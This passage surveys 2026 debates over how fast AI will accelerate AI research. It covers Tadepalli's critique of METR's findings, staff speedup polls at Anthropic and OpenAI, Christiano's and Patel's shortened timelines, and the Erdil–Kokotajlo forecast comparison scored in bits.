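Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later reconsidered. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) repeats the argument that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration, and also checks the claims about labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, which implies a gain of only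 about 1.3-fold.

The question is good because people answer it with what they would sacrifice instead of how fast they feel. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest systems with GPT-5.2, an older model, not with having no AI. The 1.3 figure therefore excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company than the one METR studied.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose new models caught up with its rivals' in the autumn even though its internal systems had seemed weaker. If having the best internal AI led to the fastest progress, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to excel at other work, and METR's report has no bearing on that possibility.

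Two well-known sceptics of a fast takeoff changed their views substantially. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2021 that progress would be gradual, now gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030, and AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. One reason was METR's report. Another was AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and what that implied for AI research.

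Patel's argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. Much of it is, since researchers can check whether a training method lowers the error. But AI systems did worse in TasteVal when the scoring method was hidden, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Patel changed views without using a formal model, so nobody can calculate how surprised Patel should have been or identify which assumption failed.

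Ege Erdil changed position less. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that both did not consider the difference huge and thought even a 20% chance warranted a serious plan.

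Events up to 2029 will only partly settle their disagreement. If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50% and the explosion happens, he will have given the outcome 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, a gain of 1.3 bits on the scale that Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their bet. If it doesn't happen, Erdil will gain 0.7 bits. Their predictions for 2027 offer an earlier test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
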